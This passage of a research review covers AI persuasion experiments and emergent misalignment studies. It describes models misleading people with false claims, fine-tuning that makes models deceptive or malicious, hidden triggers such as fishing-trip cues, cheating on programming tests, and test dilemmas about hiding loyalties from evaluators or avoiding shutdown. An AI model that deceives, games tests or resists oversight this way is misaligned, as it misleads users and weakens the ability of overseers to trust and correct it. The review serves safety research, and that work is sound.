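Selection still raised the overall persuasiveness of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from an average of 7.3 without it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference.

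The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Copying successful conversations was much less effective than choosing each reply for its predicted effect.

### More claims, and more false ones

Instructions mattered about as much as selection. The researchers compared eight prompts, including a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain one. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain prompt: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. Hackenburg and colleagues put the largest gain from persuasion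 training or selection at 51% and the gain from prompting at 27%.

Tailoring replies to the participant made little difference. The team gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate, but that share usually fell when persuasion rose.

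| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 points | +4.9 points |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.5 points | −16 points |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4.5 | +5.0 points | −10 points |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, Grok-3 | +2.8 points | −28 points |
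| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The rows for the facts-and-evidence prompt compare it with the other seven prompts. Accuracy fell most with this prompt and with whatever OpenAI changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. Selection alone, the cleanest comparison, resulted in only about two fewer accurate claims per hundred. Roughly three in ten claims in the small Llama model's ordinary replies were wrong before selection.

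The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Conversations under these combinations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which nearly seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and about one inaccuracy (16%) in an average conversation.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 points but it persuaded people no better. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable effect on persuasion beyond that of the total number of claims. The models probably made false claims because they ran out of good facts when they had to produce twenty in nine minutes.

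Much of this persuasion was therefore legitimate. A voter who changes her mind after hearing five true and relevant facts has not been manipulated, and Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion as long as she knew what the replies were meant to do. It is harder to say whether the false claims were lies as *Truthful AI* defines them. The reward model did not score replies for truth, but it apparently gave higher scores to claims in general and not to false ones in particular, which is closer to carelessness than to lying. Fact-checking claims one by one also misses a common way to mislead, since twenty true statements that all favour one side would pass.

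### Models against skilled people

If experience with human persuaders prepares people for models, models should be no more persuasive than a skilled person. Earlier evidence was mixed. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models could match people, but that this depended heavily on the circumstances.

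*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. In most groups, the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

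| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points afterwards. During the coaching, they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place.

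The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limit, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations had as many turns as before, so the AI's advantage did not come from longer conversations.

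People are familiar with the debating tactic of piling up facts, but they have had little practice resisting it at a model's speed, because no human opponent can produce 300 words in a second. A KL penalty would not discourage the tactic, because a reference model tuned as an assistant already writes long, factual replies.

The advantage also held for donations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and Claude by 21.

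Most of the change in opinion had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A single conversation does limited lasting harm or good, but the experiments did not test what happens when people talk to a persuasive model every week.

### Whether people notice

Recognising a tactic helps only if people can tell when it is being used on them, and in the 2026 experiments they mostly could not. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Knowing that the persuader is a machine may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated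 did not make them less persuasive.

A quiz with money at stake further supports the idea that people can defend themselves. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paired quiz takers with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, and for each one the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

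This design separates honest persuasion from deception. When arguing for the right answer, Claude persuaded quiz takers 89% of the time and people did so 85% of the time. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded 46% of the time and people 35%. Accuracy was 70% for quiz takers who worked alone, 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62% when a person did. Claude's lead may be larger in deception partly because people's 85% success rate in honest persuasion left little room for improvement. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it was still better at misleading.

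Quiz takers also learned to distrust the models. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. The decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude's later suggestions 60.5% of the time if they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, and 72.6% of the time otherwise. They did not lose trust in the human persuaders in this way.

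That is the result to expect if the familiar-defences argument is right, although the analysis was exploratory and Claude was still about four points ahead by the last question. The defence also depended on quiz takers knowing some of the answers. Someone who hears 37 claims about housing policy in 15 minutes may be unable to check any of them, and so is less likely to notice a false one.

### What carries over from human experience

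Fraud and consumer law protect people best when they stand to lose money. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false or misleading statement in order to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss. Making the statement through a chatbot should be no defence. But the offence requires the person to know that the statement is or might be misleading, and a developer who selects replies for persuasiveness may never see the false claims in them. A trader can break consumer law by misleading customers unintentionally, but that law applies only to trade. Changing someone's view of net zero takes no money from them, and Britain's advertising code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters.

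Persuasion by a model differs most clearly from human persuasion in scale. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour and could hold one conversation at a time. A model can hold thousands at once without its replies becoming less patient. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. People's defences against persuasion often depend on it being expensive, because a campaign that can afford only a few canvassers has to leave most people alone.

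Tailoring looks less powerful than many people fear. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the lean came mainly from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary, and they concern agreement with users more than persuasion. But tailoring can be difficult to see, because a user who sees only her own answers can't compare them with other people's, the way neighbours can compare what a canvasser told each of them.

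The time people will spend talking to a model limits how much it can persuade them. The 2026 experiments paid people to hold conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time. People who already use a chatbot every day might talk to it for that long, since they start the conversations themselves.

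## Narrow training that brings out deceitful characters learned from text

In most of the experiments so far, a model learned to flatter or mislead because something in its training favoured doing so. But in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to lie about facts, praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model had learned malicious characters from human-written text and the training brought one of them out. If so, the text that a KL penalty relies on is also a source of the problem.

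### Insecure code and two controls

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code with a security flaw. Such a flaw might let a stranger read a company's customer records. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaw. The model learned to imitate the answers, without a reward model.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control conditions. In one, the model learned to answer the same requests with secure code. In the other, it learned to give the same insecure code, but to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control model became broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and it seemed to matter that the model gave it to users who had not asked for it and did not know it was insecure.

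The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found a rate of 20% on eight questions it had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions it had registered in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the largest increase was 23 percentage points, on a test of deception, compared with 13 points on their own broader test.

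Results for other models vary a good deal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code in two runs. Only two models became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) scored answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. GPT-4.1 scored 93 before fine-tuning, 42 after training on insecure code, and 94 after training on secure code. Two large Qwen models lost 5 and 11 points after training on secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind may explain part of their larger drop with insecure code.

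### One model, many authors

A pretrained model has to continue text by nurses, swindlers, satirists and fictional villains, and it does this best if it can infer what sort of person is writing. Costa and Vicente describe the persona selection model, an account in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Giving users insecure code without warning them is more typical of a malicious or subversive character than of a competent assistant. Training on such answers therefore shifts the model towards malicious or subversive characters, who also behave badly on other subjects.

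A simplified version of this account treats the model as a weighted mixture of characters:

$$P(\text{text})=\sum_c w_c\,P_c(\text{text})$$

Here *w* is the weight of character *c*, and *P* with the subscript *c* is the probability that this character would write the text. If training worked like Bayesian updating, each example would multiply the odds of the villain against the assistant by the ratio of their probabilities of writing it. Suppose the villain starts with odds of one to a million and is twice as likely as the assistant to write each insecure answer. After 20 examples the two would be about equally likely, and after 30 the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the villain. When the user has asked for insecure code, an honest assistant is as likely as the villain to supply it, so the odds would not change, which matches the teaching control.

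The numbers are only illustrative, because real fine-tuning adjusts parameters in small steps and is not exact Bayesian updating. The account also leaves unclear why the weight should go to the villain rather than to a well-meaning but careless programmer, who would write insecure code too.

### The features OpenAI found

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They began by showing that training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance has the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

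The team then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. It had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at each token. The team trained it on activity from the pretrained version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text, so the features should reflect what the model had learned before it was trained as an assistant.

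Next, they ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice, and listed the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They artificially increased each feature's activity in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers while leaving the text coherent.

They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. Without further training, raising it made the original model answer like a comically evil character. Lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In a public collection of web text, the feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, including a passage where wartime airmen joke about their attacks. It was also active when chatbot users asked a model to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including long passages of satirical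 bad advice.

Features other than the toxic persona also seem to contribute to deceit. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements, while raising one of the sarcasm features did lead to false statements. The team also studied a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It showed no misalignment on the main test questions, but it more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools it did not have. In a version of GPT-4o trained on similar cheating, the team found a feature that was active when one character deceived another. Raising this feature in the original GPT-4o also made it give such confident answers more often.

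Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as imitation. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for giving bad advice, it became misaligned on other subjects too, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A reward is a single number and contains no example of malice, so they suggest the training may have drawn on something already in the model. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the version with it. When GPT-4o learned by imitation, earlier safety training made no such difference. We would expect this contrast from base rates, because reinforcement learning depends on what a model already writes, while imitation supplies the answers.

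### Villains on the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Raising one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly picked features had almost no effect in the three other models.

To find out what text these features respond to, the researchers searched a million web documents. The top results included fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion posts. The researchers then tidied these documents, paired each with a suitable request, and fine-tuned models on them. This did not reliably cause misalignment; the highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini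 wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8%. The model with the highest rate gave incoherent answers only 5% of the time.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may tie an existing character to the role of assistant rather than create a new one. Unlike a villain's speech on a fan page, a harmful reply to a user is an example of how an assistant answers questions. However, the synthetic examples also differed in their machine-written wording, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these two differences. Wang and colleagues similarly saw less than 1% misalignment from human-written insecure code and wrong mathematics answers, after excluding models that had become incoherent.

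### Doubts about the villain

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Costa and Vicente note that a model instructed to play an evil character shows a different pattern. This is good evidence against a single switch that turns the whole model evil, and fits better with a shift in weight that depends on context.

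*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started with the best alignment scores tended to lose the most. But in the OpenAI experiments, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Costa and Vicente think models also get worse at keeping characters apart. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about morality in the role of each of 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, it chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. It chose them 73% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

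Some of the findings may also depend on incidental features of the data. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported a similarly fast recovery, but attributed it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. As of November 2026, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

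### Adding a KL penalty

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty most directly, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with and without a KL penalty. The penalty measured each model's divergence from its instruction-tuned version before this training. They computed the divergence on the supplied answers, whereas RLHF computes it on replies the model writes itself.

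The table shows results for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with β set to 0.1. Each cell gives the rate without the penalty, then with it.

| Training data | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Incoherent, unrelated questions | Harmful, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 19.0% → 0.6% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 2.3% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
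| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 11.2% → 0.5% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 19.4% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

On unrelated questions, the penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misaligned answers and 90% to 97% of the incoherent ones. Here it restrained behaviour learned from human text about as well as it restrained nonsense, but it often fails to do the same with flattery. This is probably because flattery earns a reward that can outweigh the penalty, whereas hostility on unrelated questions was a side effect that nothing in this training directly favoured. On the subject of the training examples, which did favour harmful answers, the penalty removed only 31% to 62% of them.

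The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, although 5.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned after legal training. Each figure comes from a single run. The penalty also did not restore the original behaviour, since only 0.08% of the smaller model's answers were misaligned before training.

The penalty that limits how much bad advice a model learns can also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues taught the model an arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. It solved 30% to 38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% with the penalty. The original model would almost never have written the required answers, so the penalty for them was high. The penalty did no damage on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model that started at 66% reached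 91% without a penalty, 88% with β at 0.1, and 61% with β at 1.

Choosing better examples worked at least as well. The researchers mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless answers, selecting those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This removed about 94% of the misalignment and preserved almost all of what the model learned about the trained subject.

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the text it is applied to. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice with a KL penalty computed on about 300 examples of helpful, honest answers to other requests. The penalty preserved the model's general behaviour better than adding the same examples to the training data did, but it still somewhat reduced performance on the medical task.

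In their other experiment, on sycophancy, they trained a small Gemma model to confirm users' correct answers about greatest common divisors and never showed it a wrong answer. The model then began to confirm wrong answers too, including ones about capital cities and medicine. A KL penalty on examples of correcting users about capital cities looked promising, but results varied widely between runs.

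### Misalignment that comes back or stays hidden

The protection may not last once the penalty is gone. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo's team explains that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the model's parameters than becoming misaligned on only one subject. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment also returned during longer training even with a different defence, which blocks selected internal features.

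Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training at that point kept an average of 93% of the coding skill. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that general misalignment is easier to learn, but it suggests why limiting how far training moves a model can work, since the model learns much of the task before further training makes it broadly misaligned.

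Tests on ordinary questions can also miss the misalignment that remains. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on harmless conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 20% of the data. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as a Python string. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. This model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching control, which had seemed clean, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

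These experiments did not include a KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would prevent the hidden triggers. A penalty computed only on ordinary conversations might well fail to prevent them, because a model can change how it responds to a rare cue without changing its behaviour in those conversations.

### Whether the deceit was already there

The evidence favours the view that narrow training both draws on an ability the model already has and teaches it something new. Raising a single feature made models malicious without this training, so they must already have been able to produce such answers. But the assistant's base rate for them was only 0.08%, which was real protection in ordinary use. Training taught the model to give bad code or advice, and probably also to play, as the assistant, a character it had previously used only for other speakers. Changing the pretraining text about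 AI may not prevent this, since all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after such fine-tuning even though their pretraining text differed.

The change required little KL divergence by the standards of RLHF. Going from 0.08% to the 25.3% that followed legal training requires at least 1.2 nats. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 1.2 nats would take only 0.06 points off the reward. A complete switch would require 7.1 nats, less than the 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful stories. Ordinary RLHF is unlikely to bring out open hostility, because raters would seldom reward it, but raters might reward a more skilful deceiver with the same base rate.

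If a developer used the misaligned model as the new reference, a policy could return to the original 0.08% with an even smaller divergence, about 0.3 nats.

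## Changing the text or the reference model

Developers decide what a reference model learns from, so they can change its base rates. They can alter the pretraining text, or tune the pretrained model for honesty before using it as the reference.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Web text contains many accounts of AI systems misbehaving, from science fiction about murderous computers to technical papers on models that deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether models learn this behaviour from training on text about it. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens.

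The researchers trained the first model on an ordinary mix of text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary mix plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

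The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the designing AI's values while making it look obedient to evaluators. Other questions concerned deception, sycophancy and deliberately poor performance on tests. The bad option always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers asked each question in eight formats and put the options in both orders, because small models often favour an answer for its position.

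They then gave all four models the same further training, first on example conversations and then on comparisons between answers. The added documents described situations from the article questions but not from the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, and its last two columns cover only the article questions.

| Pretraining text | Pretrained, article questions | Pretrained, textbook questions | After further training | Same, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
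|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on questions that the documents did not cover. After further training, the gap between the first model and the last shrank from 36 points to 22, or to about 25 with the instruction, so 60% to 70% of the effect remained. Adding documents only in the last 1% of pretraining brought the final rate to 15%, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

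The size of the effect calls for some caution. Choosing between two printed options is much easier than behaving well in a long conversation, and the documents were written with similar situations in mind. Stories about kindly AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less. Ordinary training without the special documents can also reach a low rate. OLMo-2 7B, trained this way, chose the bad action 8% of the time when given the same instruction, though it differed from the four models in many other ways.

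Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI, so even the filtered model was trained on text about human swindlers, flatterers and bad-tempered relatives. The results suggest that a model can predict that an AI assistant will behave better than the people described in its training text, but they do not show what would happen if that text contained no human lies.

The improvement would only slightly increase the KL penalty on the bad action. If the final rates of 35% and 13% were base rates for written replies, a policy that always chose the bad action would have a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the first model and 2.0 from the last. At a β of 0.1, the two penalties would differ by 0.1 points of reward. If raters favoured the bad action by 0.1 points, the best policy would choose it 59% of the time with the first model as the reference and 29% with the last. If they favoured it by a full point,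 both figures would exceed 99.9%.

### Labelling, rewriting and commenting on harmful text

*Pretraining language models with human preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) was an early step in this direction. It compared five ways of using a score for human preferences during pretraining. The best overall was conditional training, which labels text as good or bad so that the model learns from both and developers can later ask for the good kind. Filtering out low-scoring text gave better results than conditional training on a coding test, and a third method held up better when people tried to provoke toxic replies.

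In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues where an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those into short moral essays.

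The researchers tuned the models as assistants and then trained them briefly on school mathematics, because even harmless training like this can weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
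| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The warning tags were special tokens scattered through harmful text. When the finished model wrote a reply, a search procedure dropped the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. The last row therefore reflects both this filtering and a change in what the model tends to write. Teaching the tag only during later tuning left the rate at about 30%.

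Filtering alone made the models less safe, and the same group found this again in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They introduced the rewriting and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. The pretrained models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Under ordinary generation, the safest models were trained on safe text first and on the rewritten material from 20% or 60% onwards. With the tag-based search, introducing the material from the start worked better.

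In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the harmful text and added comments to it. A language model wrote these comments as short first-person reflections, guided by a written list of values, and the researchers inserted them into about a tenth of the documents. In one test dilemma, which bears directly on honesty, an AI discovers that the results of a drug trial are fabricated and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep a life-saving drug.

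In models with 3 billion parameters, adding reflections throughout pretraining reduced the rate of risky choices in such dilemmas by 18 points. Neither filtering nor adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining produced this improvement. In a smaller model trained on less text, the reduction was about 2 points and depended on later tuning with examples in the same reflective style. Further training on chemistry weakened the values and raised compliance with direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, but mixing in 5% safety examples largely prevented the damage.

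Minder's late reflections failed, but Tice's documents worked when added in the last 1% of pretraining. The tests may explain the difference, since Tice's documents described situations like those in the questions, while Minder's reflections never mentioned the dilemmas. If so, late additions can teach a model how to act in particular situations, but broader values take longer. None of these experiments measured whether the models flattered or misled people in conversation.

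### Why deceit is hard to filter out

Filtering works best on a subject with clear limits. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model suppressed a targeted capability, which stayed suppressed through 10,000 steps of training intended to restore it. A developer can search for documents about a technical subject, but deceit is harder to filter because it appears in many kinds of text, such as job applications and product reviews. It also can't always be identified from the text alone. Whether "your story is ready for publication" is honest or flattering depends on the quality of the story.

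Carroll and colleagues show why manipulation is especially difficult to identify. They find that definitions of it rely on four things: an incentive to influence someone, an intention to do so, how unaware the person is of the influence, and harm. A web page seldom shows what the writer intended or stood to gain, and is even less likely to show whether readers noticed the influence or were harmed by it. The researchers conclude that there is no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it.

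Developers mostly filter by topic instead. The safety filter in *JT-Safe* (2025) screens for pornography, politics, illegal content and advertising. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to remove propaganda from the training text of a model for 34 European languages. They blocked websites known for spreading it, but still found hostile material in the Russian text. They then sorted that text into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. This must have discarded some honest writing about history, and it would not have removed dishonest text on other topics, such as a false advertisement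 for a used car.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a pretraining corpus is deceptive or manipulative. The closest figures come from *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to label three million web pages. One of its categories, toxic "ideological harm", covers health disinformation, political radicalisation and pseudoscience. It made up 0.2% of pages in Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web, and 0.5% and 0.6% in C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned collections. These figures are probably too low, because on pages that experts had also labelled, GPT-4o found 57% of the ideological harm, compared with 87% of the harmful sexual content.

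State media are easier to count, because a program can identify them by their web addresses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that they supplied 0.36% of the pages in English FineWeb in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a multilingual version. The count includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT, so it doesn't measure whether the pages are true. The paper also shows how a corpus can get worse without anyone adding to it. In 2024 many independent outlets stopped letting web crawlers copy their pages, and by mid-2025 government-controlled outlets supplied 93% of the English state-media pages.

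The KL penalty depends on what the model writes when asked a question that tempts people to lie. Even an accurate count of deceptive pages in a corpus would not give the base rates for that situation, since the count might be one in 200 because most pages are recipes, match reports and instruction manuals. The Diplomacy players who marked 4.9% of their messages as lies gave a more relevant figure, but only because they knew when they were lying and had agreed to record it.

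### Whether a model needs to have read the bad text

A model trained on text without lies might be easy to fool and poor at spotting lies in its own drafts. The best-known experiment behind this argument concerns toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

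| Later treatment | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers think that when a model has few examples of toxicity, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too, and that more examples make the representation more distinct. The benefit peaked at about 10% and then declined, and strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

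The results for misbehaving AI fit this account up to a point. Tice's third model, which was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model after further training. But when the researchers added those documents only late in pretraining, the model chose the bad action about 45% of the time, more often than the ordinary one. Removing the natural text about AI also did little harm when the good examples were included. The model trained with both changes finished with a bad-action rate of 7% with the instruction to be honest and 16% without it, compared with 9% and 13% for the good examples alone. Those examples often showed an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, so a model may need to learn what misconduct is without needing every raw example on the web.

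The 4chan result may not carry over to deceit. Abuse is usually visible in the words themselves, but a skilful lie can read exactly like a true statement, so more examples of lies might not help the model distinguish the two. Li and Chen's team tested only toxicity and suggested that others try different features. A separate reason to keep deceitful text is that developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, and a reward model built from one with no exposure to lies would be bad at recognising them.

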